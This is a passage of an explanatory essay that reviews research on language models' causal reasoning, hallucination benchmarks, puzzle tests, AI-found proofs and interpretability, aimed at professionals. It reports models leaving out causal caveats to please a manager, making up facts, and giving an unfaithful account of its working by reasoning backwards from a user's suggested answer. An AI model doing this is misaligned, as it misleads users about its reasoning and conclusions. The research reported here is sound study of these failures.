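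Some of the altered CLadder questions are also badly garbled. One printed example reads "Will X₂ coffee increase the chance of ringing X₁?", because the program replaced "drinking" with X₂. In the printed freckles question, freckles are X₃ in the data, but the final question is about X₂. Yu and Zhou argue that grammar cannot explain the drop, since scores hardly changed when they altered questions that already used nonsense words. But models were close to guessing on those questions, and two of the smaller ones gave the same answer almost every time, so their scores had little room to fall.

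The main experiment also required an immediate one-word answer. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost only about 3 points on CLadder. That fits the results for GPT-5.5 and suggests that some of the apparent lack of ability comes from not letting models work through the problem first.

### Long counterfactuals

A court assessing lost profits may have to work out what would have happened over several years if a contract had been honoured. CLadder doesn't test such open-ended reasoning, because it supplies every relevant factor and accepts only yes or no. Wang and colleagues built WhatIfBench for open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. They collected 611 candidate questions from sources such as the *xkcd What If* site and alternate-history forums, and kept 220 on science, history and society.

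These questions have no single right answer, so Wang and colleagues score the explanation. GPT-5.4 breaks each answer into claims and causal links, then judges whether the answer's own text supports each link. It also marks the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as staying within the imagined premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score averages the two marks. GPT-5.5 got 65 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.7 got 59, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Max and GLM-5.1 got between 52 and 56.

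Among answers that scored below 60, the most common fault was a gap in the causal chain, which affected about half of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70% of DeepSeek's. About 15% of GPT-5.5's weak answers, and 30% to 39% of those from the other models, also slipped from the counterfactual back to what really happened. This second fault is more worrying for a lawyer, because an answer that returns to the real events without saying so no longer addresses the counterfactual question.

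It is hard to know how bad a score of 65 is, because Wang and colleagues report no scores for answers written by people. They also instructed the judge to reject a link unless the text clearly supported it, so a historian writing a few paragraphs might lose many points for omitting steps that seemed too obvious to mention. The judge does not check whether the causal links are true. The ranking seems fairly reliable, since Claude Sonnet 5 put all six models in the same order when used as the judge, and scores agreed reasonably well with human ratings.

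All these tests give the model a fixed text, so they do not show how well it would find a cause by experiment. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) prove that an agent's action counts as an intervention in Pearl's sense if the agent's choice does not depend on the things that normally determine the factor it changes. Running code or writing to a database can meet this condition, but rewording a question to the same language model does not. In Lampinen and colleagues' text game, even an early base model used such interventions successfully, with considerable help. A low score on written counterfactuals is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would find a fault in a program it can run.

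### Knowing the objection and leaving it out

Professionals more often face a number that suggests a cause, and someone who wants to act on it, than a problem that comes with a causal diagram. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested whether models would point out that such a number did not establish a cause.

Okumura wrote six scenarios about companies adopting AI. In one, firms that used AI had labour costs 15% lower on average, but they might also have differed from other firms in size and industry. Each scenario had two versions of the prompt. One asked the model to examine the data academically, "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the other asked for management advice to present at a meeting. Four models answered each version ten times, giving 480 answers. Okumura counted an answer as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder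 or the possibility that the effect ran the other way. In a second experiment, he repeated the requests for advice and then asked the model to reconsider its answer from the perspective of causal relationships.

| Model | Cautious when asked to examine causes | Cautious when asked for advice | Cautious after the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
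| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The reminder did not mention confounders or any other specific problem, so the models must have been able to identify such problems themselves. Their failure looks like a lack of caution. Okumura suggests that training models to be helpful may encourage this failure, which is plausible, but he did not test training methods.

Both the academic prompt and the reminder explicitly asked about causes, so the experiment mostly compares models that were asked about causes with models that weren't. It does not isolate the effect of an academic setting. The comparison still matters, because a manager who knew to ask about confounding would be in less danger. The study is also narrow, since all six scenarios concern AI in business and the prompts were in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.7 graded every answer, including its own. Okumura checked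 50 of the grades and agreed with 90% of them, but all 50 were for advice from that model. He did not test human consultants, who might also leave out the caveats when a client wants a plan.

Chang and Geng gave six models 1,360 scenarios designed to tempt them into treating a correlation as a cause. GPT-5.2 got 96.3% right, which is among the better evidence that recent models can avoid this mistake. It corrected 24.5% of its roughly 50 errors after feedback about the outcome alone, and 77.6% after a critique of its causal reasoning. Many of the errors therefore seem to have occurred because the model skipped checks it could perform. However, the researchers criticised only answers they knew to be wrong, and some critiques drew on the benchmark's own information, so a user without the answers would probably see less improvement. They also found that forceful criticism could make weaker models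 worse.

The wording of the request made a large difference in Okumura's study. One of the six requests for advice asked "How should we judge this?", and 34 of the 40 answers to it were cautious. The other five took a course of action for granted, for instance by asking how to explain a plan effectively, and only one of the 200 answers to them was cautious. Okumura noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and only one scenario used the open wording, so something else about that scenario may explain part of the difference.

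## Tests on rare facts and unfamiliar problems

When people say that language models fail in rare cases, they may mean facts that very few people have written down, or problems unlike those in the training data. A solicitor who needs the filing deadline of a small tribunal needs a rare fact, which she has to know or look up because she can't reason her way to it. If she has to work out how two familiar rules interact in a situation no court has considered, she has an unfamiliar problem, and looking things up will only partly solve it. Test results on the two have diverged widely. In late 2026, some of the best models still often make up facts they don't know, while AI has solved unfamiliar problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

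### Knowing more and guessing less

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of hard factual questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer costs nothing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists each model's net score per 100 questions, its accuracy, and a hallucination rate, which looks only at the questions the model failed to get right:

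hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, 68%, but a net score of only 46. It must therefore have answered about 22 of every 100 questions wrongly, or roughly 70% of the 32 it did not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it answered about 59 of every 100 questions correctly and about 5 wrongly.

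| Per 100 questions (rounded) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Declined or partly right | 10 | 37 |
| Chance that a definite answer is right | 76% | 93% |

Fable answers more questions correctly, so it is the better choice when wrong answers carry no penalty. The last row matters more to a pharmacist reading an answer. If each wrong answer lost three points and both models answered as before, Fable would score about 2 and Carbon about 45. With a nine-point penalty, Fable would fall to about −130 and Carbon would still be above zero.

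OpenAI's newest models resemble Fable in this respect. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on these questions, with a hallucination rate of 59%. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol has a rate of 55%. Artificial Analysis gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon a rate of 4%, the lowest of any model. But Argon doesn't have one of the three best net scores, and with so few wrong answers, that means it got fewer than half the questions right.

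A spread from 4% to about 70% among leading models fits better with Kalai and colleagues' argument that the singleton bound doesn't apply to finished assistants and that developers can train them to abstain. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models inevitably hallucinate on unknown facts. Some developers have evidently trained their models to abstain, while others seem to have accepted more wrong answers in exchange for more right ones, or to have had less success in preventing wrong answers.

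The hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so a model that got 98 questions right and the other two wrong would have a rate of 100%, although hardly anyone would call it unreliable. The questions are also much harder than the average query. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the benchmark in October, it removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. A 22% error rate on the remaining questions therefore doesn't mean that a model gets 22% of everyday queries wrong. Leaked questions do not seem to be a problem, because 86 models scored almost the same on the published questions as on the secret ones. However, the scores don't show how often each fact appeared in the training data, so they measure difficulty more directly than rarity.

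### Asking about things that do not exist

Testing models on rare facts is difficult because somebody has to know the right answers to thousands of obscure questions. Jung and Gonen (2026) avoided this problem in *PHANTOMBENCH* by inventing obscure terms and events. A program cut up real terms and names and recombined the pieces into new ones, such as the legal term "contempt bonis", the disease "myelopathy carcinomas" and the "Dock Hill miners' strike". It then discarded every result that appeared anywhere in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, leaving 62,411. Any model that defines "contempt bonis" or gives a date for the Dock Hill strike has made up the answer.

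Only six models were tested on the full set, all of them open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Google's Gemma 3 12B treated the invented concepts as real 73% of the time, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did so only 7% of the time. Llama's result is less impressive in light of its answers about real concepts, because the models that most often declined to answer about invented concepts also tended to decline more often about real ones.

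On average, the six models wrongly accepted a nonexistent term 16% of the time when asked whether it existed and 33% of the time when asked what it meant. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the study, showed the same pattern on a smaller set of about a thousand invented terms, with rates of 6% and 42%. It could often recognise that a term was bogus, but did so much less often when the question assumed the term was real. Similarly, Okumura found that models could identify the flaw in a correlation but mostly didn't mention it when a manager wanted a plan. A junior doctor who has misread a handwritten word will naturally ask what it means, which is the riskier way to ask.

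Some of the 42% is unfair to the models. One of the invented diseases is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can damage people's skin, so a model that sensibly explained the phrase as a skin reaction to levamisole would be counted as hallucinating. Jung and Gonen found by web search that 4.6% of the concepts they checked probably exist, and removing these did not change their conclusions. But a search for exact matches would miss some phrases that merely make sense, and such phrases hurt a model's score most on questions about meaning. Invented names and events, such as the Dock Hill miners' strike, have no such sensible reading, and Gemini 3.6 Flash still went along with 31% of questions about their meaning and 28% of those about place.

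Jung and Gonen compared how often eight models declined to answer questions about invented concepts, rare real ones (at most 15 appearances in the documents) and common ones (at least 500). Models that declined more often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on rare ones, with a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.31 for common ones. This is decent evidence that models treat rare terms and invented ones similarly. It doesn't show how often models are wrong about rare terms, because a model that answers a question about a real disease may be right.

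Two of their smaller results should worry anyone buying specialist software. SaulLM, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers trained further on legal text, treated 90% of the invented legal terms as real, compared with 64% for the general model it was built on. The medical results were mixed. Google's MedGemma did far better than its general counterpart (47% against 90%), but BioMistral did worse than its own (76% against 67%). All of these models are small, and SaulLM dates from 2024, so the results don't show that today's legal products have the same fault. But further training on law evidently does not always make a model more careful about law, and a buyer can easily test a product by typing in a few terms that do not exist.

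A model that admits it doesn't know something can still make false claims in the same reply. The researchers read 64 replies in which a model had properly said it did not know the answer, and 11 of them contained a falsehood about something else. When asked about a "Delta Air train crash", one model replied that this was not widely known, then described a collision at Los Angeles airport that the researchers marked as invented.

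### What search changes

Retrieval should help most with rare facts, because a fact that appears once in the training data may still have a web page. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial assistants with web search often avoid treating an invented term as real, presumably because the search finds nothing, though they did not measure how often. They also note that hospitals and security services often cannot let a model search the open web.

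Google DeepMind (2025) separately scores answers from memory and answers found by search. Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions answered from memory and 55% fewer on questions answered with search. It led the combined ranking at the time, which also counts questions about images and supplied documents, with a score of 68.8%. Those models are old now, but it makes sense that search would improve faster, because learning to read a page well helps with every page, while learning an obscure fact helps only with questions about that fact.

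A model that can search relies less on memory, but it can still go wrong when the documents it reads disagree. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three older OpenAI models questions with two contradictory sources. Without instructions on how to handle the conflict, GPT-4o-mini picked one source in all ten cases. When told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, it never did this, but it also refused one of ten questions it could have answered.

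A separate safeguard did much worse, missing seven of the ten conflicts. It blocked answers that changed when the question was repeated or reworded, or that had little overlap with the supplied text. GPT-4o-mini kept answering from one source, so its answers were consistent and well supported by half the evidence. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on SimpleQA would probably miss such conflicts too. The test used only ten questions per condition and old models, so it cannot give a current error rate. But lawyers will recognise the failure, which resembles a memo that accurately cites one of two conflicting judgments and gives no sign that the other exists.

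### Familiar tasks in unfamiliar versions

The best experimental support for the parrot image comes from tests with ciphers. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict text would do better on tasks and answers that are common in text, even when frequency ought to make no difference. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People on internet forums have long used a shift of thirteen, which turns "cat" into "png", to hide spoilers, but hardly anyone uses a shift of two, which turns "cat" into "ecv". The two are equally easy to undo by following the rule, but GPT-4 was much better at decoding the common one.

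GPT-4 also decoded hidden messages more accurately when they were likely sentences (51% correct) than when they were unlikely ones (13%), even though the procedure is the same for both. Evidently it was partly decoding and partly guessing what somebody would have written.

McCoy and colleagues repeated the work in 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It did far better than earlier models on the uncommon versions of tasks, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely. Working through the steps had reduced the bias toward probable answers but not removed it. If newer models still have some of that bias, a lawyer should check contract summaries for unusual clauses that the model may have silently replaced with the usual ones.

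In *GSM-Symbolic*, Apple researchers Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) found something similar in school arithmetic. They turned 100 word problems from a popular test into templates and varied the names and numbers. Most models scored a few points lower on the new versions, which suggests they had partly memorised the originals, although GPT-4o's score barely fell.

Accuracy fell further when an irrelevant remark was added to a problem. In one problem a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the altered version mentions that five of them were a bit smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. The weakest models lost as much as 65% of their accuracy, and even o1-preview fell from about 95% to 77%. A model that subtracts the smaller kiwis has matched a common pattern (a number and a qualification near the end usually mean subtraction) without accounting for what the remark means.

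### Puzzles that nobody could solve

Apple's next paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), reached a much bigger audience. It tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that a program can make harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven discs and 1,023 for ten. The models coped with small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Close to that size they also began to write less reasoning, though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm barely helped.

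Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which first appeared with Anthropic's model Claude Opus as co-author. He pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three have no solution, yet the researchers had scored the models as failing for not finding one. He also argued that long lists of moves hit the limit on how much a model can write, and showed that models could produce a short program that solves the fifteen-disc tower.

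Lawsen was right that the paper included unsolvable river crossings, which is a serious mistake. His point about length is weaker. A tower of fifteen discs takes 32,767 moves, which may well not fit in a model's output, but the models were already failing at around eight to ten discs, and a thousand moves fit comfortably. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* and found some support for each side. Models solved river crossings with more than a hundred pairs when the puzzles were solvable, but they still went wrong on the tower at about eight discs.

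A small, constant error rate on each move could produce a collapse like this. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete a seven-disc puzzle without an error 88% of the time, a ten-disc puzzle 36% of the time, and a fifteen-disc puzzle practically never. Most people would also lose their place somewhere in a thousand moves, and would sensibly write a program instead. Such errors don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew, but they do make a score of zero on a long puzzle poor evidence that a model has not learned the rule.

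All these results describe models from 2023 to 2025. The leading models can now solve word problems for schoolchildren with little difficulty, and an assistant that can run code can decode any shift cipher or solve the Tower of Hanoi with any number of discs by writing a few lines. Harder and newer problems are now a better test of whether models can handle unfamiliar ones.

### Proofs that were in nobody's text

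On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s.

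That problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables work similarly, with one product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column. The minus signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly. The new theorem implies that the permanent has no such shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

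These results are a different kind of evidence from a benchmark score. Clarke and colleagues could reasonably suspect that models had seen CLadder's questions or had picked up patterns that reveal a yes or a no. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so no training text contained one, and a surface pattern can't make a proof valid. These theorems are therefore counterexamples to the claim people make about mathematics that a model which gets something right must have read it somewhere. The causal parrots conjecture made the same claim about causes.

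People deserve some of the credit. Alpöge steered the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, though he told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The models had also been trained on most of the mathematics that the proofs build on, but the mathematicians who tried and failed had read it too.

### What is left of "stochastic"

In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender (2026) looked back on five years of other people using her phrase. She answered those who point to novel output by saying that the word "stochastic" allowed for new combinations from the beginning. She wrote this some months before the November proofs, but it applies to them as much as to a new short poem.

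This is a fair reading of the 2021 paper. Bender and her co-authors wrote of stitching sequences together, and they never said that a model could only copy. However, every text is a new combination of old pieces. Alpöge's proof and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem both combine symbols that other people had used. If "stochastic parrot" covers any string of symbols a model could possibly produce, then no output could count against it, and it gives no reason to expect failure on the next problem. Bender accepts the first point, since she says the phrase is not a testable hypothesis. But many people who use the phrase offer it as a reason why a model will fail, and for that they need a claim that could turn out false.

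Parts of the 2021 wording do make such claims. One is that models work "haphazardly". A program that strung together plausible mathematical sentences at random would not reach a valid proof thousands of lines long in the lifetime of the universe, so the models were not working haphazardly in the ordinary sense of the word. Another is that a model works "without any reference to meaning". If that describes what happens inside the model, researchers can test it by examining the model. If it means that nobody intended anything by the text, the proofs are not evidence against it, because a proof can be valid whoever or whatever wrote it. The prediction in *Embers of Autoregression*, that models do better on what is common in text, is more useful than either claim because it specified where models would do badly, and the experiments largely confirmed it.

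### What the proof checker did

The proofs came with versions in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A Lean proof begins with definitions and the statement of the theorem, then gives an argument in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the whole proof if one does not follow, however persuasive the rest may be.

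The first Lean version of the Riemann proof had 17 million lines, more than anyone could read. The Lean community certified it the next day after several independent checks, and a version of 76,000 lines followed within the week. People still had to check that the statement at the top was the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier with the same name, which takes some expertise but only about a page of reading.

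Lean also works on mathematics that people already know. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its models put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into formal language in 30 hours. Wiles published that proof in 1995, so this was closer to translation than discovery, though the models had to fill every gap the original leaves to the reader.

A checker can make a system usable even if it is usually wrong. Suppose a model's attempts to prove a theorem each have an independent 1% chance of success. In 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. The checker rejects the failures, so only a correct proof is published. Without the checker, someone who picked an attempt at random would have a 1% chance of getting a correct proof, and the wrong ones might look just as good. A published proof therefore shows that a model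 can reach the answer, but gives almost no information about how often its unchecked attempts are right.

The model still has to be good enough to produce a correct proof in one of its attempts, because a checker can only reject bad proofs, not find good ones. On a problem this hard, no practical number of attempts would help a model whose chance of success was close to zero. But a lawyer or a doctor usually gets only one attempt, with no such checker to reject a wrong answer.

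Most professional work can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks a proof. Software can confirm that a cited judgment exists, but not that it supports the argument or that the judge will be persuaded. A doctor may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right, and she cannot try 500 treatments on one patient and keep the one that worked. Nobody can even state formally what a will must say to keep a family from quarrelling. People do check such work, and whether delegating it is worthwhile depends partly on how much time and money the checking takes.

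Checkers may also affect what models become good at. Developers can automatically reward a model, millions of times over, for a proof that Lean accepts or code that passes its tests. They can't check legal advice as easily and accurately, so they have to rely on ratings by people or other models. Ability may well grow fastest where checking is easy, and if so, success in mathematics would overstate how good the same model is at law. The November proofs aren't enough to tell whether it does. Finding out requires giving models professional work and having professionals mark it.

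## Evidence from inside the models

A model may reach a correct answer by recalling it, working it out or matching a surface pattern, and the answer alone does not show which. Anyone who has the model's files can inspect every number it computes. Researchers who do this have found that models build internal representations of what their text is about, and use them. But these representations often hold only what the training task required, and a model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong.

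### Reading and changing a model's activity

As a language model processes text, each layer outputs a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can train a much smaller program, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from these activations. To find out whether a model's activations indicate that a question is about a drug, for example, they would record the activations for thousands of questions, label each question as about a drug or not, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest.

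In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model was about to answer a question correctly. Models tend to do badly on recent events, so a probe could score well just by detecting that a question mentions 2025. Kazei therefore compared each probe with simple programs that used only features of the question. On Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the probe beat the best of these programs by at most about three percentage points, which is within the noise.

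Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Interventions provide stronger evidence: researchers change the activations partway through, let the model finish, and see what happens to the output. In Pearl's terms, this tests for a cause, whereas a probe finds only an association. The result is most convincing when the output changes in the specific way the researchers predicted, because damage almost anywhere in a model will change its output somehow.

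### A board the model never saw

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't show which colour is where. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) emphasises that the board keeps changing, so a player has to keep track of it.

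Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT model on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. They never gave it the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

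Their best probe predicted the state of a square from the activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The researchers then changed the activations until the probe's output showed one disc with a different colour, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with the 2.68 expected if the change had no effect. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach. This is hard to explain by memorisation, since no training game could have contained those boards.

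Later work simplified and extended the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. Using this encoding, researchers could control the model's moves with simple vector arithmetic. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) cites similar findings for chess.

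*MetaOthello* also defines a world model the way most of this research does, as an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the state of whatever produced the data. This definition requires less than the theorems about capable agents do, since the representation need not predict the effects of actions. But it is more than the 2021 paper allowed. Like the octopus on its cable, the model received only messages, and it recovered the situation behind them. However, that situation was a board with 64 squares and fixed rules, and the model had 20 million error-free games to learn from.

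### Steps between question and answer

Ordinary language is much messier than Othello. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. A single unit in such a model typically responds to many unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. So the researchers used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, to train a "replacement model" that approximates the original with 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They traced which features influenced which others, then tested the resulting hypothesis by changing the same features in the original model.

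In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so it had used the state as an intermediate step. The model also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, of the kind it might pick up from seeing the two words together, so both association and inference contributed to the answer.

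The model also planned ahead when it wrote verse. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated a word they chose at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. So although a model outputs one token at a time, it can compute further ahead. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans.

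A medical example comes closer to professional work. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in her upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, which are a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Preeclampsia was not mentioned in the prompt, but the symptoms had activated features for it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would fit a bile duct or gallbladder problem.

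This is good evidence that the model's question depended on an unstated diagnosis, but it comes from a textbook case, and the result was less clear in a harder one. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, a sensible question for telling heart failure from a blocked coronary artery. The researchers could not tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses or had only linked heart trouble with chest pain.

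### Good predictions without the underlying law

Newton's law of gravity explains why planets move in ellipses, but Kepler predicted their positions accurately without it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts orbits also learns the law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers.

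Under Newton's law, the gravitational force depends on both masses and falls with the square of the distance. The model's answers implied a different, nonsensical formula in each of five samples of solar systems, and three of those formulas did not include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a system that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, so the test could find the law.

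Vafa and colleagues also reexamined Othello. When they trained models further to output the whole board, the models often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. The models had retained the information needed to predict legal moves but were less reliable about the rest of the board. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, whose interventions tested only whether the model used the board to choose moves. Also, even an error rate of 1.7% per square means about one wrong square on an average board.

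*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a reply from Stanford, attributes the failure with gravity partly to how Vafa and colleagues set up the problem. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the model a separate token for each, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. The Stanford team used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to make the model more robust. When the model was given 100 past positions, a probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly but the forces less well. When the model was given only the last two, the probe could read the forces almost perfectly.

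The researchers describe the first model as Keplerian and the second as Newtonian. But they used only probes, so they haven't shown that the second model uses the forces. Extending a planet's path in a straight line and bending it roughly in proportion to the force predicts the next position quite well. A model that predicts well from only two positions would therefore probably contain something that looks like force anyway. The Keplerian model also made better long-range predictions. Training rewards accurate prediction, and nothing in this task favoured the deeper explanation.

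These results show that a model can predict almost perfectly while having the wrong rule, or none. So a hospital whose software predicts readmissions accurately can't infer that the software would also correctly predict what happens after a change in treatment. Because the models were small and trained on a single task, they don't show what a large language model has learned about physics or medicine.

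### Arithmetic by partial rules

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. Lindsey and colleagues cite work by Yaniv Nikankin and others, who describe arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each recognise a pattern in the numbers and favour certain answers.

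Whether these rules support the parrot image depends on what they can do. The rule for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 also operated when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement, and when it worked out from a journal's volume number that the year of publication was 1995. Memorising that 36 plus 59 is 95 would not be enough to do this. However, partial rules can leave cases where none of them applies or where they disagree.

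The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign of it in the model's activity. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, while training separately shaped how it adds.

In another test, the mismatch was more serious. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it could not calculate the cosine directly. In the prompt, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, and its activity showed that it got this figure by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to match. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model did the calculation it wrote down, and a wrong suggestion did not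 change its final answer.

These examples come from one older model working without a calculator, and don't show how often written working is misleading. But they suggest that an accountant who shows a model her total and asks it to check the sum may get back a neat calculation that starts from her total. She would learn more by leaving her figure out, or by having software redo the sum. Similarly, a lawyer who asks a model why it relied on a case gets more generated text, which may have little to do with how the case got into the memo, so reading the case is a better check.

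### How a model comes to make something up

Lindsey and colleagues also traced why their model sometimes declines to answer and sometimes hallucinates. They asked it what sport was played by Michael Batkin, a name it had no information about, and it apologised that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features was active, and these seem to be on by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. For a well-known person such as Michael Jordan, features that respond to familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features during the Batkin question, the model named a sport seemingly at random.

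A language model may answer a question because it recognizes a name, even when it doesn't know the answer. When researchers asked a model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had partly activated the model's features for familiar names, which weakened its tendency to decline. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model eventually declined to answer. A model could easily make the same mistake with a famous judge, attributing to her a judgment she never gave, because her name would be familiar whether or not the model had any information about the case.

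This account is incomplete. The researchers had to change the features by much more than they naturally vary, and activating the "unknown name" features did not stop the model from answering about Michael Jordan. The default also seems to come from post-training. When the researchers gave the same model an unfinished sentence about Batkin's sport outside a conversation format, it supplied "Pickleball".

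Other models may have the opposite default. Kazei studied three models with between 1.7 and 3 billion parameters and found no distinct internal feature for false answers, which looked like ordinary attempts to answer with a fact missing. All 147 of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals concerned events after its training data ended. It declined none of the obscure questions about earlier events and got two-thirds of them wrong.

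Kazei could make Qwen3-1.7B begin a refusal by pushing its activations in a particular direction, but only about a third of these openings led to real refusals. In the rest, the model went back to answering. Forcing the same opening word without changing the activations led to real refusals just as often. The direction therefore controls how the reply starts, not the knowledge stored in the model. Pushing the activations the opposite way turned most refusals into false answers but left correct answers unchanged.

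In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers a question. In September 2026 they reported results for ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on questions from three benchmarks. Some questions were unanswerable, either because they had no definite answer or because the documents supplied with them lacked the necessary information. Just before the model produced its first token, the researchers took the score of the most likely token for starting an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely token for starting a refusal. The sign of the difference, positive for answering and negative for refusing, matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

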